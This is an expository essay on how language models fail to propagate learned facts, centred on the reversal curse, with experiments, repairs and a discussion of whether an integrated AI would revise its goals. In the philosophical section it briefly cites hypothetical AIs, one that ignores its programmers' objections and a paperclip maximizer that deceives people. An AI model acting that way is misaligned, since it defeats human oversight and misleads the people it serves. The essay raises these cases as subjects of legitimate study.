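# Knowledge That Fails to Propagate Through Language Models' Behavior and Related Beliefs

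## What integrated knowledge is, and the argument that assumes it

In 2023, GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest language model, could usually name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but usually failed to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

This would seem very odd in a person, since anyone who knows the one fact already knows the other. Language models fail in this and similar ways often enough that a sizeable research literature studies the problem. A model may state a fact but miss its simplest consequence, or learn a correction without updating related facts. These failures matter to anyone who relies on such systems. They are also relevant to whether a more capable artificial reasoner would be a single mind, in which every piece of knowledge bears on everything it does.

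### How a language model holds a fact

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes, for every possible next piece, the probability that this piece comes next. The pieces are tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. To write an answer, the program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. Underneath is a neural network, a very large web of simple arithmetical units, and the numbers that set the strength of the connections are its weights. In training, developers run huge amounts of text through the network and adjust the weights, a little at a time, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. For a text of tokens $x_1,\dots,x_T$ and weights $\theta$, training lowers the quantity

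$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

No term in that sum represents a fact. Weights that predict text well do come to contain a lot of information about the world, because it helps with prediction. But the sum directly rewards a network only for continuing the sentences in its training text. It rewards getting the implications of those sentences right only indirectly.

In-weights knowledge is information that training leaves in a model's weights. A model can also use in-context knowledge, which is information in the text it is currently reading, including the user's question, any documents the user has pasted in, and everything the model has written so far in reply. The difference is roughly like that between taking an exam from memory and taking it with the textbook open. Pasting an article into the context doesn't change the weights, so the model won't have the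 article in a new conversation unless someone supplies it again.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen body of text. Companies use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, and researchers use it to insert a new fact and then see where the fact turns up. A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. The written steps become part of the context, so the model can use a fact it recalled in one step when it writes the next. Without written steps, any reasoning has to happen inside the network, which is called latent reasoning. A claim that a model "cannot" draw some inference is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the facts were in the weights or in the context, and whether the model could write out its reasoning before answering.

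### Three tests

Suppose a model has learned in training that a certain bridge closes on Sundays. How far that knowledge is integrated depends on three things.

A model passes the wording test if it can retrieve the fact however the question is worded. For example, it can name the day the bridge closes, name the bridge that closes on Sundays, mark the statement true in a quiz, and give it in French.

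The combination test measures whether the model can combine the fact with others it has learned. If it has also learned that the only road to the ferry runs over this bridge, it should be able to infer that no car can reach the ferry on a Sunday, even though the two facts never appeared together in its training text.

A system passes the action test if it acts on the fact when the fact is relevant. A model that draws up a delivery schedule for the ferry should avoid Sundays without any reminder about the bridge.

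Integration comes in degrees. No physical reasoner draws every consequence of what it knows, and a person who has learned the axioms of arithmetic has not thereby learned its theorems. It is therefore fair to expect a model to draw only the consequences that are one or two steps from what it knows. A failure to do so counts against integration only if the model produces the fact under some other conditions, since otherwise it may simply not know the fact.

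Another problem with the action test is that which facts are relevant depends on the agent's goal. A courier who drives up to the closed bridge on a Sunday has presumably failed to use something he knew, but a photographer who wants a picture of the bridge without traffic has not. An observer who sees only the car at the barrier can't tell whether the driver failed to use what he knew or had a goal the observer didn't guess.

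### The integrated-agent argument

A nervous passenger has read the accident rates and sincerely judges that flying is safe, but is still frightened when the plane takes off. Philosophers call an emotion recalcitrant when it persists despite a judgment that contradicts it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this case as an example. iCog's *The cognitive impenetrability of recalcitrant emotions* points out that a fear hardly qualifies if it fades once the passenger notices the conflict. It has to continue even while he tells himself that he knows he is safe.

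One explanation, which goes back to the philosopher Paul Griffiths, is that some emotional responses, including fear, come from a fast and fairly unintelligent mechanism that sorts stimuli independently of the processes that determine what a person believes. If only that mechanism classes the take-off as a danger, the passenger will show every symptom of fear and deny that there is anything to be afraid of. Desires can look similarly independent of what a person knows. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Aaronson mentions people with enormous IQs who have mastered philosophy and science and now care mostly about their heroin intake.

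If a division in the mind keeps the fear alive, then a mind without the division should not have the fear. Carried over to machines, the thought becomes an argument:

1. Human desires and fears persist against known facts because human minds are divided. The part that produces the motive does not take in what the rest of the mind knows.
2. An advanced AI would reason as one system, without such divisions.
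3. In a system of that kind, a known fact reaches every belief and every motive on which it bears.
4. So an advanced AI's motivation would not resist the facts it knows.

"Integrated-agent argument" is a label for a reconstructed argument. Its parts have all been published, but no single text seems to put them together in this form. The first premise comes from Griffiths's account of fear. The clearest source for the idea of a unified reasoner is Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*. Petersen holds that reasoning about what to do is a search for coherence among beliefs and desires, with no group of thoughts exempt from revision, and that a deep enough conflict inside one agent is evidence that there are really two agents.

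Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, comes closest to the third premise. He criticizes a familiar story in which a machine ordered to make people happy decides to put them all on a dopamine drip and ignores its programmers when they object. He argues that such a machine would know its own reasoning can go wrong, yet treat its conclusions as beyond question. Loosemore finds it incredible that any coherent intelligence could tolerate that contradiction between a known fact and its own behavior, and he expects the machine to redesign itself to remove it. Aaronson raises a milder version of the worry about the paperclip maximizer, an imagined machine in the AI-risk literature that turns everything within reach into paperclips. It is supposed to have mastered human moral philosophy in order to deceive people better, yet never to apply any of that learning to its own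 goal. Aaronson grants that this is possible but denies that it is trivial. Totschnig (2019), in *Fully autonomous AI*, holds that an AI with a general understanding of the world and of itself may well change its final goal as it develops.

These writers claim less than the argument does once its pieces are combined. Totschnig defends only a possibility. Petersen puts the chance that superintelligent machines would automatically be ethical at about 30%, and says he would have put it higher before reading Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose case for AI risk he is answering.

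The premise about human minds has some support, since there is decent evidence that what a person knows doesn't affect some emotional processing. Majeed, in *What Can Information Encapsulation Tell Us About Emotional Rationality?*, cites neurobiological work in which stimuli trigger fear without activating the cortex, and so without any influence from belief. But he also describes a slower route to the same emotion that does take in background knowledge. Pendoley (2023), in *Stubborn emotions, stubborn beliefs*, argues that emotions usually do follow changes in belief, and that beliefs themselves sometimes resist evidence much as a fear of flying does. If ordinary beliefs can be stubborn too, then removing a separate emotional mechanism would not remove the stubbornness, and an artificial reasoner with nothing but beliefs might still have it. A defender of the integrated-agent argument could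 use a looser notion of division, either encapsulation (a subsystem closed to outside information) or fragmentation (beliefs split up by situation), but would then have to show that an AI would be free of that sort of division as well.

The behavior of language models is evidence about premise 2, that an advanced AI would reason as one system, and premise 3, that in such a system facts get to wherever they are relevant. A language model is a plausible candidate for a unified reasoner because it is one network, with no separate fear mechanism added. But a single network can still operate as many parts. If it can hold a fact in a form that answers one question and not its converse, then being one network does not guarantee that information moves as freely as premise 3 describes. The wording and combination tests check whether facts reach other beliefs, and the action test checks whether they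 affect what the model does. Loosemore's machine, which knows that it is fallible and acts as though it were not, would fail the action test, and researchers can test whether capable systems can also fail it badly.

The experiments can't fully settle premise 2, because the premise is about advanced AI and the experiments tested particular models, some of them several years old. A failure that comes from how networks learn is much better evidence about future systems than one that disappears in the next release.

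### Goals that contradict no fact

The usual reason for thinking that an AI with a terrible goal would keep it, even if the argument's premises are all true, is the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom (2012) states it in *The Superintelligent Will*: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, and Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. Almost any level of that skill could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, including counting the grains of sand on a particular beach.

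One of Bostrom's qualifications concerns integration. He remarks that for an agent to have a set of motivations at all, the set "may need to be functionally integrated with the agent's decision-processes." A value that never affects a system's choices is arguably not one of its values. This remark is about goals influencing decisions, so it does not support the integrated-agent argument, which requires facts to influence goals.

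The standard model of a rational agent shows how far apart these are. Let $K$ be everything the agent knows, $P(s \mid a, K)$ the probability of outcome $s$ if it takes action $a$, and $U(s)$ the value it places on that outcome. The agent chooses

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_s P(s \mid a, K)\,U(s).$$

Knowledge enters only through $P$. However complete $K$ is, and even if the agent passes all three tests, relevant discoveries will change its instrumental goals, the ones it holds only as means, but not $U$. A paperclip maximizer, for example, will stop mining ore when it learns that scrap metal is cheaper. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* explains that such an agent needs correct answers to questions like how many paperclips a given policy would produce, and it can have them all. It makes paperclips because it wants paperclips, and its reasoning contains no mistake that a fact could expose.

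Fear of flying is a misleading model for goals, because emotions seem to be supposed to fit the facts, whereas desires are satisfied when the world changes to fit them. If a person is afraid of something harmless, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science says, the emotion ought to change. The passenger's fear represents the flight as dangerous, and the accident rates show that it isn't. A bare desire for paperclips doesn't represent anything as being the case, so a perfectly integrated mind could have that desire without contradicting any known fact. The argument's conclusion would still be true of that mind, since its motivation resists no fact, but the mind would also still have the goal, so integration is not sufficient to change a goal.

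In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung makes the same point against those who expect moral knowledge to make a superintelligence moral. A superintelligent machine might give the best answers in the world to questions about what it ought to do, and write excellent ethics papers, without caring about any of it. If its goal were to make paperclips, it would also have no reason to revise that goal, because it would judge the revision by its current goal, and the revision would lead to fewer paperclips.

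Defenders of the opposite view need an additional premise, and there are two serious candidates. One is that moral facts exist and motivate anyone who grasps them. Dung notes that both parts of this premise are respectable positions. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65% of metaethics specialists accepted or leaned toward moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, and about 41% toward internalism, the view that sincere moral judgment brings motivation with it. He replies that internalism is a thesis about what counts as a moral judgment. If a machine says killing is wrong and then kills, the internalist concludes that it did not sincerely judge killing to be wrong, which does not make the machine less dangerous.

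Petersen's candidate is more relevant here because it needs no moral facts at the outset. He points out that real goals are vague. A goal of making paperclips, for example, doesn't settle whether a staple counts, or a clip 20 nanometers long that could never hold paper. No programmer can settle all such questions beforehand, so the machine has to use its beliefs to work out what its goal is. In the formula, $U$ therefore depends on $K$ after all. Petersen adds that an agent must be coherent over time, and borrows Derek Parfit's case of a man who cares about future pain in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. For Bostrom, this man, who has no false beliefs, may be irrational in some richer sense without being unintelligent. Petersen, following the philosopher Sharon Street, asks what such a person would have to do. To save on anesthetic, she books painful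 surgery for a Tuesday. She knows she will be horrified and cancel when the day comes, so she must arrange for thugs to drag her there, which makes her look more like two agents in conflict than one agent with an odd preference.

The example shows that coherence can count against a goal that contradicts no fact, but not that it counts against every bad goal. Petersen cites Allan Gibbard's reply to earlier arguments of this type, which describes a thoroughly coherent Caligula who wants to maximize suffering on every day of the week. Petersen also concedes that his reasoning would not apply to a goal simple enough to specify completely in advance.

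Some of the remaining disagreement is about what the orthogonality thesis claims. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, calls it false if taken literally, since an agent that wants above all to be less intelligent will not stay intelligent, and an agent whose goal takes twenty years to consult would be severely impaired. He defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents with more or less any other goal *can exist*. Aaronson objects to a practical version, about what to expect of the systems people actually build, so he and Armstrong could both be right.

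For those systems, $P$ and $U$ may not be cleanly separable anyway. Armstrong points out that many designs, including neural networks and human beings, have no distinct utility function that could be removed and replaced. A language model stores whatever goals it has in the same weights as its factual knowledge. The formula can describe how such a system behaves but not how it is structured internally, and whether a newly learned fact will change what the system pursues has to be tested by experiment.

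## The reversal curse in trained and deployed models

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" does not thereby become able to answer a question that gives B and asks for A. This is about the simplest way to fail the wording test, since answering the reversed question requires no second fact or calculation. They illustrated the failure with Tom Cruise and his mother, but could study it more cleanly in models they had fine-tuned themselves.

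The "is" in "A is B" stands for a relation. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) writes a fact as $A\,R\,B$, where $R$ is a relation, and its reversal as $B\,R^{-1}A$, where $R^{-1}$ is the inverse relation. If $R$ is "has as mother", then $R^{-1}$ is "is the mother of". Swapping only the names in "Tom Cruise has Mary Lee Pfeiffer as mother" would give the false statement that he is her mother, so a model that doesn't produce that statement has made no mistake.

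### Models trained on invented facts

Outsiders rarely know what text a commercial model was trained on, so its failure to reverse a real fact could have many causes. In their Experiment 1, Berglund and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing the facts. They randomly paired names and descriptions written by GPT-4 to create people like Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". For 30 of these people, the training text always put the name before the description, and for another 30 it always put the description first. A further 30 appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that the model could learn that such facts can be stated either way. The researchers wrote 30 paraphrases of each fact in each order used. They fine-tuned models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family on these sentences, then asked about the facts in wordings that were not in the training text.

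For the description-first people, the largest model, with 175 billion weights, answered 96.7% of questions correctly when given the description and asked for the name, but 0.1% when given the name and asked for the description. For the name-first people, it scored 50.0% in the trained order and 0.0% in reverse. The 50.0% is partly due to the scoring, which required an exact match, because a long description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name.

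A score of zero could still hide some partial learning. If training on name-first sentences had left even a weak link from the description back to the name, the right name would have become a little more probable without becoming the model's top answer. Write $d$ for the description, $n$ for the right name and $n'$ for a random name from the same training set. A weak link would show up as

$$\log p_\theta(n \mid d) > \log p_\theta(n' \mid d).$$

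Berglund and colleagues compared the probabilities of the correct name and a random name in 12 fine-tuned models, three at each of four sizes, and found no statistically significant difference in any of them. In 11 of the 12, the correct name was on average slightly less probable than the random one. These results are stronger evidence than the zero scores against the idea that the models had partly learned the reversal.

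Much of the paper is about trying to remove the effect. The researchers included people described in both orders, and they added paraphrases because they had earlier found that paraphrasing helps models generalize from a fact. They also varied the training settings and tried Llama-7b, a model from Meta. In a run with 40,000 documents, the smallest GPT-3 model scored 99.9% on description-first facts in the trained order and 0.0% in reverse. Prompt tuning, which leaves the weights unchanged and learns a string of numbers to place before the input, did no better.

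These models can easily reverse a statement that is in the prompt. When Berglund and colleagues gave GPT-3 models of four sizes three worked examples, followed by a statement to reverse, every score was 100% except for one of 96.67% from the smallest model. So the reversal curse affects only knowledge stored in the weights.

Berglund and colleagues accept that they can't test directly whether a model has "deduced" the reverse of a fact. A model might draw that conclusion in training and not write it down, since training rewards it only for predicting text. They reply that people write facts in both orders, often within one document. A text that says Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space is likely to also contain "the first woman in space, Valentina Tereshkova". A good predictor that has met one order should therefore raise its probability for the other. These models didn't, so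 they failed at prediction whether or not they made the deduction.

In Experiment 3, the training text contained instructions instead of facts about people. One version had the form "Answer [question] with [answer]" and the other "Answer with [answer] when you see [question]", with 1,100 question-answer pairs in each. For 1,000 of the pairs, the training text also included the question followed by its answer, so the model could learn how to follow the instructions. The researchers tested it on the remaining 100. Llama models of three sizes gave the instructed answer more than 80% of the time when the instruction put the question first, but less than 7% of the time when it put the answer first. The few correct answers in the second case were probably luck, because a model that repeats any plausible answer from its training will sometimes be right.

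The failure therefore extends beyond names. In this case, the model failed to apply a rule for its own behavior only because the rule's two halves came in the wrong order. The failure also doesn't seem to come from trouble understanding inverse relations. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) found that models do about as badly on symmetric relations, such as "is married to", which are their own inverses.

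### Evidence from pretraining

Fine-tuning on a few thousand short, machine-written sentences is a poor imitation of pretraining, the long first stage of training in which a model learns most of its facts. At about the same time, two other groups using quite different methods found the same asymmetry in pretraining.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) examined pretrained models with up to 52 billion weights. An influence function estimates how much adding a particular text to the training data would change the probability of a given output. The most influential training passages for completing "The first President of the United States was" with "George Washington" consistently mentioned the office before the name.

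The researchers then wrote test passages about a fictional politician, Zorald Pfaff, first President of the Republic of Astrobia. Rewording a passage barely changed its influence as long as the name came last, but putting the name first reduced it sharply. The remaining influence was the same after they deleted any mention of his office, so it came only from the presence of the words "Zorald Pfaff", not from information about who he was.

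The effect extends to translation, which is more a skill than a fact. Training passages with an English text followed by its Mandarin translation strongly influenced English-to-Mandarin output. Grosse and colleagues report that swapping the two halves reduced this influence by at least a factor of ten. In the example they print in full, the drop was smaller, from 0.116 to 0.030. But a passage with only the Mandarin scored 0.020, so the English half added very little when it came second.

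Influence functions approximate how a finished model would respond to small changes around its final weights. Grosse and colleagues say that models might still learn to generalize across word orders through processes that the method misses. Testing this directly requires control over all of a model's training data.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, had that control because they trained models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography began with the person's name and gave their birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and employer's city. With enough paraphrasing and sentence shuffling, models answered forward questions about these people with an average accuracy above 96.6%, so the facts were in the weights. They then trained models on reverse questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half.

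Accuracy stayed near zero even when the question supplied all six attributes and required only a first name, and even with larger models and datasets of millions of people. It rose only when the researchers rewrote the biographies to put some of the attributes before the name. The practice questions rule out one explanation for the failures in Experiment 1, that nothing had taught the models how to answer reverse questions. Allen-Zhu and Li's models had seen thousands of correct answers to such questions and still almost never answered one correctly for a new person.

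They conclude that generative language models "cannot perform inverse knowledge search, period". Their experiments support the narrower claim that these models can't do so for a fact that appears in only one order, if they have to answer straight away.

### When the answer is among the options

All of these tests ask the model to produce an answer or measure the probability that it would. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned six open chat models on Berglund and colleagues' invented people, then tested them with both open questions and four-option multiple-choice questions, where guessing gives about 25%. The ranges below show the lowest and highest scores among the six models. Open-question scores measure word overlap with the correct answer, and multiple-choice scores are percentages correct.

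| Order in training | Open question, wants description | Open question, wants name | Multiple choice, wants description | Multiple choice, wants name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | 91.5–97.4 | 0.3–3.9 | 65.3–74.7 | 64.8–78.3 |
| Description first | 4.9–11.1 | 84.6–94.2 | 24.2–28.2 | 22.3–31.4 |

The curse appeared in both directions on open questions, but the multiple-choice results were surprisingly different. Models that had learned name-first facts could almost never produce the name from the description, but could usually pick it out of four options. After learning description-first facts, models could name the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" when asked directly, yet did little better than guess when the name was one of four options.

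Lin and colleagues attribute both results to a bias toward names. When they told the models to write down a relevant fact before choosing, the fact had a name as its subject in 70.5% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the question. One model had learned that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is Uriah Hawthorne. Given four names, it wrote that Xavier Pendleton was the composer and chose him. A model that starts from names can recall facts it learned with the name first, but not facts it learned only with the description first. Neither longer training nor practice on multiple-choice questions about other people removed the bias.

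Lin and colleagues take the success on name-first facts as a counterexample to the claim that models cannot grasp the equivalence of A and B, and they suggest that the curse is more likely a weakness in backward recall. They are right that "fail to learn 'B is A'", the phrase in Berglund and colleagues' title, is too strong if it means that training leaves nothing of use for the reverse question. But multiple choice also makes the question easier, because a model given four names can go from each name to its description, the direction it learned, and pick the one that fits. It needs no link from the description to the name. The description-first results support this explanation, since a link that worked in both directions should have helped there too. The data are therefore compatible with models learning facts in one direction only and multiple choice letting them use that direction. They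 also show that the models could not access description-first facts even in the direction they had learned.

### Deployed models

Experiment 2, the source of the Tom Cruise example, tested knowledge that a commercial model already had. Berglund and colleagues took the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb and asked GPT-4 to name their mothers and fathers. It was right 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. They then asked it to name a child of each parent. It succeeded for 33% of the pairs, even though they asked ten times and counted one correct answer as a success. Because the list included only pairs for which GPT-4 had correctly named the parent, its accuracy on these facts fell from 100% to 33% when the question was reversed.

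The paper calls its conclusions from this experiment "somewhat tentative", with reason. GPT-4's training data were unknown, the model may have been trained to withhold information about private individuals, and a different prompt might have raised the score. Privacy training is probably a minor concern, since early Llama models without it were also much better at naming parents than children. The unknown training data are a bigger problem. Articles about film stars mention their mothers, but few articles are about the mothers. The reversal curse would explain the gap if GPT-4 had mostly seen the star's name first, but the experiment can't establish that it had. It does show that a widely used model could recall simple facts much better in one direction than the other.

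Famous books and poems make a somewhat cleaner test because their lines nearly always appear in the same order. Allen-Zhu and Li found that GPT-4 could give the next sentence of *Pride and Prejudice* 65.9% of the time and the preceding sentence 0.8% of the time. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025) used 496 pairs of lines from famous Chinese poems. GPT-4o (August 2024 version) scored 82.7% when asked for the next line and 34.3% when asked for the preceding one. LLaDA, a model that doesn't generate text from left to right, had a much smaller gap, scoring 48.8% on next lines and 42.4% on preceding lines, though it was far worse than GPT-4o at giving the next line.

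*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent measurement of the reversal curse for ordinary facts. It tests 13 models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A direct question asks for the item that comes later in the Wikipedia passage, and a reverse question asks for the earlier one. Reverse questions sometimes need extra detail to narrow the answer. "Which film premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival?" has many answers, so the question also names the director. The researchers used web searches to remove facts whose questions still had several answers. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply the missing item when given the original passage up to that point.

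When GPT-5 had to reply without reasoning first, it correctly answered 82.9% of direct questions and 74% of reverse questions about facts it had stored. Every other model except Gemini-2.5-Flash also did worse on reverse questions. The gap persisted when the researchers included facts that the models had not been shown to store, and when they compared only answers of the same type, such as people or places. Rephrasing a question without reversing it did not significantly change any model's performance. For 40 to 50% of the facts that the larger models did not fully know, they got only the reverse questions wrong.

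Reasoning before answering nearly closed the gap for GPT-5. It raised the model's score by 12 points on direct questions and 19 on reverse ones, which cut the difference from 9 points to 2. It narrowed the gap in nine of the 13 models, but not in Gemini-2.5-Flash or in Google's small open Gemma 3 models. Allen-Zhu and Li had observed one way written steps can help. When asked for the Bible verse before a given one, GPT-4 wrote down the given verse's number, subtracted one and recited the verse with that number, so it never had to recall anything backward.

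A gap of 9 points is much smaller than the one in Experiment 2, but the two don't measure the same thing. The celebrity test used a relation that text nearly always states in one order, whereas many of the Wikipedia facts must appear somewhere on the web in the opposite order too. A model that couldn't reverse facts could still answer those from memory. Berglund and colleagues had predicted that large, varied training sets would mask the curse in this way, and that the exceptions would be among things people rarely write about. The 74% is good evidence of how often a user will get a right answer about a Wikipedia fact, but weak evidence that GPT-5 can reverse a fact that its training data states in only one order.

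Calderon and colleagues draw a more optimistic conclusion from their own multiple-choice questions. In that format, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. They infer that the models hold the association in both directions but have trouble recalling it, and Calderon and Yona (2026) call the reversal curse "a recall problem" in a Google Research post.

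That is a fair description of what a user sees, but as an account of how models store facts it has the same problem as Lin and colleagues' result. The options in a reverse question are candidates for the earlier item, and a model can check each of them in the forward direction, so one-way storage would predict the same scores. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found signs of separate entries for the two directions even in models trained to answer in both. Either account counts against premise 3 of the integrated-agent argument, that a known fact reaches everything it bears on, because a fact that a system can retrieve only from one end, or only with the answer in view, does not reach every question it would settle.

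The measurements also include no models newer than GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro, which newer models have since replaced. Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the celebrity test on models of that generation or later.

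## Why facts are stored in one direction, and what the repairs achieve

When a left-to-right model trains on "Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time*", it sees the name before predicting the title, so training raises the probability of the title given the name. The model has to predict the name without seeing the title. If $A$ is the name and $B$ the title, the sentence adds terms for $\log p_\theta(A)$ and $\log p_\theta(B \mid A)$ to the training objective, but no term for $\log p_\theta(A \mid B)$.

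The laws of probability do connect the two directions:

$$p(A \mid B) = \frac{p(B \mid A)\,p(A)}{p(B)}.$$

A system could therefore answer the reverse question by checking every name it knows to find the one that best predicts the title. A language model that must answer immediately doesn't seem to run that search unless it has a short list of options. *The Factorization Curse* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) describes the problem in similar terms. The joint distribution over names and titles can be split into conditional probabilities in either order, but a model that learns one split doesn't automatically learn the other.

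### A memory that works one way

The same thing happens in a very small memory. Researchers often treat a weight layer in a language model as a linear associative memory, an idea from 1972. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) uses a version in which a matrix $W$ turns a key vector $k$, which encodes an entity, into a value vector $v$, which encodes the model's stored knowledge about that entity, so that $Wk = v$.

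Let the vector $a$ stand for Daphne Barrington and $b$ for her film. Both have length one and they are perpendicular, so $a^\top a = 1$ and $a^\top b = 0$. The simplest matrix that leads from the director to the film is $W = b a^\top$, and it gives

$$Wa = b\,(a^\top a) = b, \qquad Wb = b\,(a^\top b) = 0.$$

The director retrieves the film, and the film retrieves nothing. With $a = (1,0)^\top$ and $b = (0,1)^\top$,

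$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The 1 is the link from $a$ to $b$. The link from $b$ to $a$ would be the top right entry, which is still 0. Setting it to 1 gives $b a^\top + a b^\top$, which gives the right output for both questions but stores the links as two separate entries, so either could change without the other. Making the two vectors overlap wouldn't help, because $Wb$ would then be a weak copy of $b$, the film, rather than its director.

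Gradient descent builds this kind of one-way matrix. With a squared-error loss, each correction to $W$ is a multiple of $(b - Wa)\,a^\top$, which changes the output only for inputs that overlap with $a$. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* derives the same asymmetry for a one-layer version of the standard left-to-right transformer. In that model, $Y_{B,A}$ measures how strongly a visible $A$ supports predicting $B$, and $Y_{A,B}$ measures how strongly a visible $B$ supports predicting $A$. Training on the forward sentence never changes $Y_{A,B}$, because $B$ isn't in the text the model sees when it predicts $B$. In a two-token example with all weights starting at zero, $p(B \mid A)$ approaches 1 while $p(A \mid B)$ stays at chance, however long training continues. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*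 (2024) had already proved a similar result, and its experiments produced the curse with much smaller token vectors than the proof assumes.

### The forward-only theorem and the identity bridge

In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) proved a theorem about the weights a model ends up with after long training on forward facts alone. In their example of married couples, "Alice's husband is Bob" is a forward fact and "Bob's wife is Alice" is its reverse.

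The theorem makes strong assumptions. The model has one layer, and every person is a single token with a vector perpendicular to all the others. The vector for "wife" is the negative of the vector for "husband". Attention, which sets how much each earlier token counts, is fixed and gives the person and the relation equal weight. Under these conditions, an earlier result implies that gradient descent with small steps drives the trained weights toward the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm that gets every training fact right by a fixed margin. (The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and it is small when a few simple patterns account for the whole matrix.) Ma and colleagues show that if there are at least two couples and this matrix is unique, its reverse block, the part that would lead from husbands to wives, contains only zeros, so the model gives every possible wife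 of Bob the same score.

Their repair adds sentences that carry no information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". They call these an identity bridge. A single couple, with the relations left out, is enough to see why they might help. Let the columns of a matrix stand for the inputs Alice and Bob, the rows for the same two people as outputs, and $g$ for the untrained link from Bob to Alice. The forward fact alone and the forward fact with the bridge require

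$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & g \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & g \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first matrix has nuclear norm $1 + |g|$, which is smallest when $g = 0$. The second has nuclear norm $\sqrt{3 + g^2 + 2|1-g|}$, which falls from about 2.24 at $g = 0$ to its minimum of 2 at $g = 1$, so minimizing the norm fills in the missing link. Ma and colleagues prove that in their full model, the bridge likewise makes the correct reverse answer rank above every other.

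In a real model, the repair works about half the time. A Llama model with a billion weights, fine-tuned only on forward facts about 100 randomly matched couples, got 0% of reverse questions right. Adding the bridge raised that to nearly 50%, and the result was similar for parents and children. The bridge that worked was the sentence "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", used along with six copies of each forward fact. The plainer sentence "The name of Alice is Alice" didn't work at all, and a model trained on it often answered that Bob's wife was Bob.

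The result also depended heavily on the assumption that each person is one token. Accuracy was close to 100% when the "names" were one-token numbers, about 50% for two-token names and 10% for three-token names. The successful sentence also carries some relevant information, because it puts "wife" next to "husband" and trains the model to produce Alice in answer to a question about a wife. Still, no training example goes from Bob to Alice, so the experiment is good evidence that a left-to-right model can sometimes learn the reverse of a fact that its training text states in only one direction.

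### Training on the missing direction

Most repairs are more direct and train the model to predict $A$ from $B$. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text twice, once as written and once backward. Reversing word by word also reverses names, so a model trained on "Pfeiffer Lee Mary" may be unable to produce "Mary Lee Pfeiffer". Two other methods worked better: one kept names intact, and the other cut the text into random chunks and reversed only the order of the chunks.

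Reverse training with random chunks raised a 7-billion-weight model's accuracy on reverse questions about invented celebrities from 0% to 99% when it had learned name-first facts. When it had learned description-first facts, so that the reverse answer was a whole description, accuracy rose from 4% to 70%. The gains on real celebrities were much smaller. Golovneva and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-weight model from scratch, and reverse training raised its success rate at naming a celebrity within ten tries, given a parent, from 3.9% to 10.4%. That model scored about two points lower on standard benchmarks than one trained on ordinary text with the same amount of computation.

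Reverse training lets models recall facts in a second direction, but it doesn't make their knowledge flexible in other ways. In a test with invented biographies, models trained on reversed text with names kept intact could give a person's full name from six biographical details 99% of the time, but were right only 0.3% of the time when asked for just the last name. Models trained on text reversed word by word were right 99.3% of the time on last names and 0% on full names. A model with a general record of who the person was should have been able to do both.

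Masked training is another way to address the missing direction. A masked language model learns to fill in blanks using the text on both sides, so when the name in "A is B" is blanked out, the model has to predict $A$ from $B$. Masked diffusion models such as LLaDA generate whole answers this way, starting from blanks and filling them in over several steps.

That explanation is incomplete, according to *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*. The training example is "\_\_\_ is B", with the blank at the start, whereas the reverse question is "B is \_\_\_", with the blank at the end, and practice on one need not help with the other. In a one-layer model, the support that a visible $B$ gives to $A$ is a product,

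$$\alpha_{i,j}\,Y_{A,B},$$

where $\alpha_{i,j}$ is the attention that the blank at position $i$ pays to $B$ at position $j$. Only $\alpha$ depends on word order. Training on "\_\_\_ is B" increases $Y_{A,B}$, and "B is \_\_\_" can draw on the same number, provided that the blank still attends to $B$ from the other side.

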